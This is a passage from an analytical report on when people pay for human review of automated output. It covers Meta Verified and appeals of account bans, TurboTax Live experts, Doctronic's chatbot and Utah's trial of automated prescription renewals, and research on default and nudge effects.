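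Unlike someone ordering a translation, these buyers already know what they have lost and usually have a good idea of whether they broke the rules. A user who values an account at $1,000 should be willing to spend $14.99 on a month of Meta Verified if it raises the chance of recovery by 1.5 percentage points. Many people may therefore buy it even if it rarely works, so strong sales would be poor evidence that it works.

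### What Meta Verified promises

The table shows the creator plans on Meta's sales page. Prices are for one profile, and the Standard plan costs $11.99 on the web.

| Plan | Price per month | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $14.99 | Chat or email with an agent at any hour |
| Plus | $49.99 | The same, with faster resolution |
| Premium | $149.99 | The same as Plus, with a call from an agent on request |
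| Max | $499.99 | The same as Premium, with "active case monitoring" |

Meta warns that round-the-clock support "may not be available to all subscribers". It does not promise in any of the plans that an agent will review a ban or be able to reverse one. An agent who only explained how to appeal would still be providing the support described in the Standard plan.

Meta is also introducing a broader subscription, Meta One, which builds on Meta Verified but limits access to human agents more tightly. According to Meta's description of the plans, Advanced includes one chat with a human agent a month, Expert includes five, and Max has no limit. The cheapest business plan, Essential, includes a badge but lists no human support. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* gives test prices of $14.99 a month for Essential and $49.99 for Advanced. Meta Verified Standard also costs $14.99 a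 month, and it includes access to a human agent.

The Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps* reports that Meta One had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials by September 2026. Many of those customers may have signed up for AI features or a custom app icon, so the figure does not show how many people pay for human support.

### Why a banned user may be unable to subscribe

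A user must be logged in to an account to buy Meta Verified, and Meta One requires an account "in good standing", so a user whose only account is banned can't buy either. They can open a new account and subscribe with that, but Meta prohibits people from creating accounts after a ban, and support officially covers only the subscribed profile, not the banned one.

Subscribing in advance avoids this problem but is expensive insurance. The Standard plan costs about $180 a year. Suppose a user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken ban each year, and support would reverse half of those bans. Ignoring the badge and other benefits, the subscription is worth its price only if losing the account would cost the user about $360,000. A business that finds most of its customers on Instagram may lose that much, but few other users would.

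### What happened to people who paid

Some subscribers did get their accounts back. During Meta's first test of the service in Australia and New Zealand, Social Media Today reported that Mark Bowness had spent years trying to recover a Facebook advertising account, and that it was working again within days of his subscribing.

*Paying Meta for 'Verified' Facebook customer service still can't restore stolen account* (Koury and Sierra, 2024) describes two Californians who paid for support, with different results. Tova Ridgway had tried for months to recover a stolen Facebook account and had even gone to Meta's headquarters. After she paid $14.99, an agent restored the account within a day. Daniel Gomez was suspended when Meta suspended a fake Instagram account that hackers had set up using his Facebook profile. He paid for three months, about $45, and had nearly two dozen chats without success.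 One agent asked whether he was calling about bullying and then sent him back to the automated help page.

Gomez could not tell whether he was talking to a person. Koury and Sierra concluded from his chats that both humans and bots had replied to him.

The two cases may have differed because of what the agent had to decide. To restore a stolen account, an agent mainly needs to establish who owns it. Restoring a suspended account also requires overturning a decision that the user broke the rules, which an ordinary support agent may lack the authority to do.

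These reports come from the users themselves and don't show how often paying works. People with unusual stories, whether of a quick rescue or months of failure, are more likely to contact a television station. Meta could compare how often it reverses bans for subscribers and for other users accused of breaking the same rules. It would need to allow for subscribers being more likely to run businesses or to have proved their identity.

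### Bans in 2025 and 2026

Germany's digital services regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about unjustified restrictions on accounts and services, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). The regulator covers other platforms as well as Meta's.

The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises a 2026 New York Times investigation into several bans at Meta. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, accusing her of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review.

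After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the Times intervened. Someone at Meta evidently could restore the accounts, but the ordinary appeals process had not brought her case to that person.

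In August, *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn't know why* (Foran, 2026) reported another unexplained ban. In September, Jasmine Ault, also from Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post drawing on Canadian Press and CBC reports, says that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, and that she could reach only chatbots.

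A decision within minutes suggests that no person considered the appeal, though a reviewer might need only a minute for a case that looked clear. Hanson's week-long wait is also inconclusive, because the appeal could have been queued for either a person or a program.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) adds that the group behind the petition offers account recovery services, so it has a commercial interest in the issue. Some signatories may also have deserved their bans. The petition shows that many people are unhappy with the process, but it doesn't show how many bans were mistakes.

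### The Oversight Board's decision

Meta set up and funds the Oversight Board to review its content decisions. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on June 4, 2026, the Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. It agreed with the ban of an Instagram account that had more than 70,000 followers and had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

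The Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or believed it was wrong to. Many wrote that no person seemed to have been involved in the decisions, or even in rejecting their appeals. Many also said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content.

Some commenters had opened new accounts just to buy Meta Verified but could not get meaningful help. Others said that Meta then disabled their new accounts for breaking the rule against returning after a ban. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one user describes reaching a supervisor on the "Meta Pro Team" who sent only templated replies. Support staff also used that team name with Gomez.

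The Board did not investigate these complaints individually, and it described many of the experiences as anecdotal. It made no finding about Meta Verified. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* attributes the complaint about a lack of "meaningful assistance" to the Board, but the Board was summarizing the comments.

The Board's own criticisms mainly concerned the rules and the process:

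- Meta's explanations of its penalties contradict each other. One page says that a 30-day restriction may follow five violations, while another says ten.
- On Instagram, the only penalty before a permanent ban is losing the ability to broadcast live, which many users never do.
- Reviewers lack a clear framework for deciding when one serious violation justifies a permanent ban.
- Meta did not promptly review the threats against the journalist. It acted only after she complained to employees she knew.

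Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta and instead set out principles for the whole industry. It said that users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and that running an appeal through the same automated process that made the original decision is not effective. It also wants platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a ban.

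This asks for less than human review of every appeal, and much depends on how Meta identifies an edge case. If software makes that decision, a mistake it makes with high confidence may never reach a person, as happens with confidence thresholds in document processing. Hacked accounts are particularly difficult because the software can be right that a post is illegal but wrong about who posted it. A reviewer who sees only the post will agree with the software. To find the error, they would also need to see the account's history, such as a recent login from a new country followed by a password change.

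Meta had promised in January to implement the Board's decision, in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). In its first statement after the ruling, Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban and promised initial responses to the recommendations after a review. Users cannot take their own bans to the Board because it does not yet have a mandate to hear them, as Board member Michael McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*.

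### Meta's case for more automation

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years and that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. It said people would still play "a key role" in the most critical decisions, including appeals of account disablement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) goes further, saying that the company's experts make the final decision on these appeals. If that was already the practice everywhere, users who believed that only software had rejected their appeals were mistaken. Meta could settle this by telling each user whether a person reviewed their appeal.

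Meta also argues that the software makes fewer mistakes than people. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught twice as much violating content as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. By July, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts was claiming that, overall, the company's new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about.

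Meta's own figures compare the new tools with people without giving the error rate of either. If the 13% refers to the share of decisions that are wrong, total mistakes would still rise once the software made 15% more decisions than people had. The figures also cover enforcement in general, not appeals. Even if software is more accurate than people on average, a person reviewing an appeal may catch errors that a second program would repeat. The age of the tools also does not explain why appeals failed to correct their mistakes.

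Meta has a stronger argument about scale. McConnell writes that the company disables billions of accounts a year. Most are probably fake, but if one in 10,000 belonged to someone who broke no rule, every billion disabled accounts would include 100,000 mistaken bans. Having a reviewer who earns $20 an hour spend 15 minutes on each of those users' appeals would cost only $500,000 in wages. But spammers and scammers can appeal too. If 20 of them appealed for every innocent user, the cost would rise to $10.5 million, or $105 for each mistaken ban.

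That would be worth paying if the average innocent user lost more than $105, but Meta would pay and users would get most of the benefit. Charging users for support avoids this problem and discourages frivolous requests. When Zuckerberg announced Meta Verified, he wrote that fees would cover the cost of support and limit how quickly people signed up. But a monthly subscription costs innocent users as much as guilty ones. A deposit that Meta returned after reversing a ban would also discourage scammers, without making innocent users pay for Meta's mistakes.

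### Free appeals in the European Union

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to challenge a suspension, free of charge, through the platform's own complaints system. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from making them solely by automated means. This gives a user in Lisbon a right to some human involvement, which a user in Toronto may have to hope a subscription provides. If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal from Portugal, Meta appears to have broken this rule.

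Users who lose that appeal can take the case to an independent dispute body, and the platform generally pays for the review. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, is free to users and covers six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives results for April 2025 to March 2026.

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
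|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Failure to remove a post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre examined so few suspensions because the platforms seldom sent it the content behind them. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, and sometimes sent only the user's profile description. By contrast, when a user complains about a post that is still online, the Centre can follow the link and view it.

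If a platform does not provide the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Users won 88% of all cases when these default decisions are included, but most of these wins don't show whether the platform was wrong. The rulings are not binding, and the Centre does not consistently learn whether platforms follow them. Users wait an average of 65 days for a decision, and a suspended user who wins may still not get the account back.

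### Mistaken bans that nobody appeals

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 25 of the 56 Facebook suspensions and 6 of the 20 Instagram suspensions it could examine, or 41% in total. The share of all Meta bans that are mistaken may be different. Users who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to spend time on a dispute, which raises the overturn rate. Meta may also find it easier to supply the content when the violation is clear, which would lower it. Without information on the other cases, the share of mistaken bans among the 4,600 disputes could be anywhere from under 1% to about 99%.

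Even less is known about people who never appeal. Suppose a platform bans a million real users, 50,000 of them appeal, and careful reviewers restore 35% of those accounts, or 17,500 that were banned by mistake. The reversal rate would be 35% whether 0.1% of the other 950,000 bans were wrong (950 people) or 5% were (47,500 people).

A fall in the reversal rate would be as ambiguous as a rise in unedited medical notes, because either better software or less careful reviewers could cause it. The rate would also fall if more scammers appealed. If software rejects appeals within minutes, the reversal rate could be very low, and a company might present that as evidence that its bans are accurate.

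The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule. Those counts would show which rules lead to the most bans, but finding mistaken bans would require an independent review of a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

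## Tax software and medical chatbots that sell a human expert's check

Augmedix's customers moved away from human specialists, but customers of TurboTax, an American tax program owned by Intuit, have been paying to add one. They can prepare a return with the software alone or buy one of two main versions of TurboTax Live. In one, the customer fills in the return, and a tax expert answers questions and can review it before filing. In the other, the expert prepares the whole return. The number of Live customers grew 38% in the year to July 2026, according to Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026).

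### Half the revenue, but probably not half the returns

Intuit (2026) reports that TurboTax earned $5.3 billion that year, 53% of it from Live, and that customers filed 39.0 million returns. Live, which adds a human expert, costs more than the software alone, so its share of returns must be smaller than its share of revenue. Intuit gives the growth in Live customers but not their number. The table gives estimates of Live's share of returns for three possible price gaps.

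| Average Live customer pays | Live share of returns | Average paid by a Live customer | Average paid by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 36% | $200 | $100 |
| 3 times as much | 27% | $264 | $88 |
| 5 times as much | 18% | $391 | $78 |

Some people use TurboTax free, which lowers the average price paid by customers without Live and makes the larger gaps more plausible. The review rate may be lower still, because a Live customer can ask the expert one question and then file without a final review.

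Live's exact share of returns is uncertain, but it grew by about two-fifths in a year, because the number of Live customers rose by 38% while total returns fell by 2%. If the share is 27% now, it was about 19% a year earlier. More than three-quarters of the added Live customers had upgraded from the software alone, so most of the growth probably came from returns that no expert would otherwise have seen.

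The software also improved during this period, so better machine output does not always reduce paid review. But the growth may have causes other than worry about errors. New US deductions for tips and overtime first applied to returns filed in 2026, which may have sent some people to an expert. Promotions also helped. Intuit's *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) forecast that new Live customers would rise 29%, excluding the effect of one-time offers.

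Intuit expects TurboTax Live's revenue growth to slow from 37% to the mid-teens in the next fiscal year because fewer people will upgrade. It expects TurboTax's total revenue to grow 2–3%, partly because it is lowering prices for people who file on their own. If both forecasts are right, Live's share of revenue will rise to about 59%, but some of that increase will come from the lower software prices rather than from experts checking more returns.

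### Intuit earns more when customers add an expert

Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told investors that "customers buy confidence, not code" and that they spend at least seven times as much on accounting and tax experts as on software alone. Intuit values the American market for assisted tax filing at $37 billion and the market for self-filing at $5 billion. TurboTax revenue outside Live fell by about 14% in fiscal 2026, so the business would have shrunk without Live.

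Intuit therefore has a strong reason to persuade people to upgrade. Goodarzi said the company had historically tried to increase tax revenue through pricing and by moving customers to more expensive versions. It is now building an AI assistant that can work on a return and hand it to an expert partway through. A customer who is unsure about a deduction could then get help without explaining everything again, but Intuit profits from the upgrade and would also control when the assistant offers it.

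In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all 50 US states that it had misled people into paying for tax filing they could have had free. The case concerned the software, not the experts, but customers might hesitate to trust Intuit's advice about which version they need because of it.

Selling more expert reviews does not guarantee that each review is careful. Intuit describes the expert as someone who "reviews, signs and takes accountability" for the return, and it also wants AI to help each expert serve more customers. Experts may have more time to look for mistakes if the AI takes over data entry, but they may have less if Intuit gives them more returns. Customers who feel reassured will keep buying in either case, since few can tell how thorough the expert was.

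### Why people pay to have their taxes checked

Unlike many buyers of translations, taxpayers often bear the cost of an error themselves. A taxpayer who misses a deduction pays too much tax, and one who reports too little income may later owe the unpaid tax with interest and a penalty.

In the middle row of the table, Live costs about $176 more than filing alone. If an expert has a one in ten chance of finding a costly mistake, such mistakes would have to cost the customer $1,760 on average for the check to pay for itself. That seems high for someone with one employer and no dependents, but not for someone who has just sold a house or started a business. Live also saves time, especially when the expert prepares the whole return, so many customers may buy it without expecting the expert to find an error.

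Some tax errors benefit the filer at the public's expense, such as when the software understates someone's income and the tax authority never notices. A purely selfish customer would want an expert to find only the errors that cost them money. People who buy Live may be more honest than that, or more afraid of an audit than the odds justify.

#### Whether the right people upgrade

Intuit's figures suggest that price affects who gets an expert. The company lost customers earning less than $50,000 a year to cheaper competitors and gained customers who spend more. But income is a poor guide to the risk of error. A low-paid worker who shares custody of a child may face harder questions about tax credits than a well-paid employee who lives alone.

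Some people with easy returns may also be buying help they don't need. Chief financial officer Sandeep Aujla reported strong revenue from both "simple and complex filers" as more customers chose expert help and faster refunds. He did not separate expert help from faster refunds, so it is unclear how many simple filers paid for an expert.

Intuit could test whether customers choose expert help based on need by having experts check a random sample of returns that customers prepared alone. If these contained as many costly errors as the returns that Live customers brought to an expert, people would be choosing based on worry or income instead of need.

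### A free chatbot and a $39 doctor

Doctronic lets people use its medical chatbot anonymously for free and charges $39 for an optional video visit with a licensed doctor. The company describes these terms in its proposal for a trial in Utah, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). By then, the chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats and was serving tens of thousands of people a day. Doctronic does not report there how many went on to see a doctor. If one in 100 did, 20,000 users a day would bring in $7,800 in daily fees, so Doctronic has a reason to recommend the visit.

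Even if Doctronic published that share, it would overstate the demand for review, because a doctor can also prescribe drugs, which the chatbot cannot do outside the Utah trial. Someone who is certain the chatbot has correctly identified an infection still needs the visit to get an antibiotic. TurboTax customers can legally file without an expert.

Doctronic's own research suggests that doctors seldom change the chatbot's treatment plan. In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include the company's founders, the chatbot's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. The plans differed for four patients. At $39 a visit, patients would spend $4,875 for each plan that a doctor changed, and not every change would be an improvement. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the chatbot's in 36.1% of cases.

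But all 500 of those patients saw a doctor, so the study cannot show how often the chatbot is wrong about people who leave after a reassuring answer. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone with chest pain not to worry, that person needs a doctor urgently but has lost the main reason to pay for one. While anxiety may lead tax software customers to buy too many reviews, a chatbot that relieves anxiety may lead to too few, and for the wrong patients.

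### Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. State and federal laws do not normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026. *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

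A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with the patient's record in Surescripts, a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot change the dose or start a new drug. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

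Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle called the original list of 192 drugs "very conservative". It excludes controlled substances but includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Mistakes with these drugs could be dangerous.

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review before the pharmacy gets the renewal | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
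| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | – |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | None, unless someone requests it or the software passes on the case | Every renewal |
| 3 | All later patients | Same as phase 2 | 5–10% a month |

After the first 250 patients, phase 2 begins. Doctors still read every decision, but the patient may have taken the pills by then. This later review can reveal a pattern of errors and protect future patients, but it does less for the patient whose renewal was wrong.

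The first phase is also too small to reveal rare dangers. If the software makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that it makes none with the first 250. After 1,250 patients, the chance is still 29%. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. The state's April reply to critics, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), adds that the software must show "consistent safety" before phase 2 begins.

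Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in phase 1 after seven months and describes phase 2 as a check of only 10% of cases. If the state has agreed to that, doctors will review about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' cases instead of all of them.

#### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May. They work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

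| Software's decision | Doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed this was necessary | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

At least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals that the software recommended. This figure is biased in the software's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed, so the second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the 655 approved renewals to a second doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other. That would be reassuring if the doctors had reviewed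 the same cases independently.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a fainting spell, the doctor reading the record would have no reason to suspect one, just as a doctor reading an AI-drafted medical note may not notice what is missing.

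When doctors disagreed with the software, they often wanted a laboratory result before deciding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the trial, classed the reported disagreements as posing anything from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but doctors were approving every renewal at that stage, so the safety record reflects their checks as well as the software's performance.

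#### What happens when the doctors step back

Once phase 1 ends, most of the review before a patient gets the drug will be of cases that the software passes on, currently 28% of requests. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now treats too cautiously. If the software stopped passing on exactly the cases that doctors thought didn't need review, the share would fall to 19% with no loss of safety. In practice, it would probably also let through some cases that need a doctor, and the phase 1 results would come from a more cautious version than the one working alone. The state says it is not rushing to reduce overcaution.

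Doctronic earns $39 when a chatbot user sees a doctor, but it charges $4 for a renewal, and paying a doctor $150 an hour would use up that fee in 96 seconds. Unless Doctronic charges extra for the doctor's check, it will make more money by having doctors check fewer renewals.

From phase 2, Doctronic must report how often patients ask for a doctor, which would give a rare measured rate for opt-in review. A low rate might mean that patients trust the software, or only that they want their medication quickly.

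The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That will no longer be true in phase 2. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

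Responsibility for a harmful renewal is also uncertain. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, who found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue the company, but it protects a doctor from state discipline for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A pharmacist could therefore receive a renewal with the name of a doctor who never read it. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that the renewal came from AI, so the name should not mislead them. The state has since changed the terms to clarify liability.

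### Why these buyers differ from buyers of translations and captions

Most of Rev's transcripts are made by machine, which suggests that a higher price for human work does not by itself make people buy it. People who use TurboTax or Doctronic have more at stake personally than a university that buys cheap captions, because the tax bill or illness is their own, while deaf students have to deal with the errors in the captions.

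These customers also buy in small quantities. A household usually files one federal return a year, so it can spend $176 on an expert without considering the cost of checking thousands of similar items. A company with 10,000 web pages to translate has to consider that cost.

Besides correcting errors, a tax expert can take over the paperwork and sign the return, and a doctor can examine the patient and prescribe. Customers would still have these reasons to pay even if software became more accurate than either expert. But the law could remove the need to pay a doctor for a prescription, as Utah has begun to do.

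Prescription renewals also show that people won't always pay for a doctor's review, even when their own health is at risk. A patient who takes three drugs and renews each every 90 days makes about 12 requests a year. At $39 each, doctor's visits for all of them would cost $468, compared with $48 for the automated service. Many patients would choose the cheaper option.

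## Experiments on defaults and separately priced extras

A patient who chooses a $4 automated renewal over a $39 doctor's visit gets a lower price, a faster answer and a different kind of check, so the choice does not show which mattered most to the patient. Researchers studying other products have changed one feature at a time and have studied defaults most thoroughly.

### Changing only the default

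Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan in April 1998. Employees hired earlier had to sign up. The company put 3% of the new employees' pay into a low-risk fund unless they opted out or chose differently. By mid-1999, 86% of the employees hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had had longer to join. Many of the new group also kept both the 3% rate and the fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

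A default that makes people pay more for something is a closer comparison to paid human review than a retirement plan, where the money still belongs to the employee. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a randomised trial of such a default with a German electricity supplier. About 40,000 households used the same online screens to buy a contract, which included a box to tick for electricity entirely from renewable sources. For half of them, the supplier had already ticked the box. The price on the screen changed whenever a household ticked or unticked it. 7% of households bought green electricity when they had to tick the box, compared with roughly 70% when they had to untick it to opt out.

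Inattention seems to explain only a small part of this gap. When the researchers repeated the task online with 290 Americans, 84% of those who got green electricity by default could recall their choice.

But green electricity cost only slightly more. In Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future*, Lotz puts the extra cost at about €10 a year for an average household, while Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices* gives $21. Lotz warned that the result might not hold where green power costs more. Human review usually adds more to the price. Rev charges an extra $104.40 to have a person work on an hour of audio, and a preselected charge of that size would give customers a much stronger reason to untick the box.

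The default also changed who bought green electricity. Households in areas with more Green Party voters were more likely to choose it under opt-in, but local politics made no difference under opt-out. If human review worked the same way, making it opt-out would raise the review rate, but editors would get more low-stakes documents, such as lunch menus, as well as high-stakes ones, such as merger agreements. A large default effect therefore doesn't prove that buyers were getting too little review before, but it does suggest that many of them had not weighed the price against the likely loss, since the default changes neither.

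Early results can overstate the effect of a default. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) re-examined automatic saving policies using nine natural experiments and found that their effect on savings shrinks over time, because employees change jobs and withdraw their money, and many opt out of automatic increases in their saving rate. A test of opt-out review would also need to measure the review rate after a year as well as in the first month, since customers may turn review off after a few invoices.

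### How much default effects vary

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results that compared opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. In studies of yes-or-no choices, opt-out raised the share of people choosing the option by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant and positive in 46 sets of results, unclear in ten and negative in two.

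In the first section's example of 100,000 outputs, a 27-point increase in the review rate, from 7% to 34%, would reduce the errors reaching users from about 4,685 to 3,470, even if the extra reviews fell on items at random. At $0.20 a review, each additional error caught would cost $4.44, which is worth paying if an average error does $10 of harm in total to the people affected.

The average effect is a poor forecast for any particular product, though. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other decisions, and smaller effects on environmental decisions. They also worked better when people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as normal. Two assistants used descriptions of the studies to judge how people were likely to see each default, so these findings are tentative. Most of the variation in effects remained unexplained.

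Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that defaults are weaker when people distrust whoever set them. Palmer found that translation clients often suspect an agency of looking after its own interests when it recommends better service, so they might untick a preselected human edit. A default of no review doesn't arouse this suspicion, because the seller appears to be saving them money. Some customers may take that default as a sign that the machine's output is good enough.

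### The dispute over nudges

A default is a kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. In 2022 researchers argued over whether nudges work at all. Mertens and colleagues had combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which many researchers would call small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high.

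In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this bias. The table gives average effects in standard deviations. For studies that reported several results, the last column uses only the most precise one.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
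| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Maier and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on structure, a category that grouped defaults with other changes to the options people face. Plausible effects ranged from zero to 0.43, and they did not report a separate estimate for defaults.

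Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* says the article would now be titled "No Overall Evidence", because some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. It still estimates that only 21.5% of the effects in the academic literature are larger than 0.3.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) questions the near-zero average because the correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and that researchers left those results unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot. Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 among results in the expected direction, though anything from 0.14 to 0.60 is plausible.

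Defaults come out of the dispute better than most nudges. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) were sceptical of nudges in general but named defaults as an exception, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Both teams used a correction called trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills in their results. It cut the average effect for nudges in general from 0.43 to 0.08 but raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because such corrections are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

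The individual trials may be better evidence than the averages. A gap of more than 60 percentage points among 40,000 randomly assigned households cannot be chance. But people are more likely to publish and retell striking results than modest ones, so a seller of human review should not expect a gap that large.

Nudges milder than a default would probably have less effect. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos of trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by government nudge units, which mostly tested reminders, simpler letters and similar changes. Nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. The government figure excludes changes to defaults. Rev's "RECOMMENDED" label on human transcription is closer to these nudges than to a preselected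 box, so it may have little effect on how many customers order that service.

### Extras that buyers overlook

When and how buyers see the price of review may also affect sales. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) models companies that sell a basic product and an expensive extra, such as a printer and its ink. Some buyers don't think about the extra when they choose the product, while others anticipate it and can avoid it with some effort.

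Suppose the extra costs nothing to supply and the most a company can charge for it is $20. Careful buyers would rather spend $5 of effort avoiding it than pay more than that. The company can charge $5 and sell the extra to everyone, or charge $20 and sell it only to the inattentive. If 40% of buyers are inattentive, the high price brings in an average of $8 per customer and the low price only $5. In general, the high price pays better when

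(share of inattentive buyers) × (highest price) > (cost of avoiding the extra)

Competition doesn't remove the high price, because companies compete by cutting the price of the basic product, using the $8 they expect to earn from the extra. A rival could pay to warn buyers about expensive extras, but it would gain no customers, because the newly careful buyers would do best to take another company's cheap product and avoid its extra.

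For human review, the prediction depends on whether the buyer later learns that a check is necessary. Someone who orders a cheap machine translation of a birth certificate may have to pay for human review on learning that the immigration office requires a certified translation. Such buyers would purchase more review than they had planned, possibly at a high price. Printers fit this pattern because their owners notice when a cartridge is empty. But buyers can easily miss an error in a language they can't read, so those who overlooked review when ordering may never think of it again. In that case, low prices for machine output and high prices for review would reduce the amount of checking.

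In the model, careful buyers take the cheap product and avoid the extra. Careful translation buyers might similarly buy the machine's draft and ask a bilingual colleague or a cheaper freelancer to check it. The seller would record those drafts as unreviewed, although a person had read them.

Many companies publish their prices for human review, so the model does not fit them perfectly. Straker, however, shows the price of its human check only when a customer selects the option, and by then some customers may have already settled on the machine's version.

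### Showing a fee late

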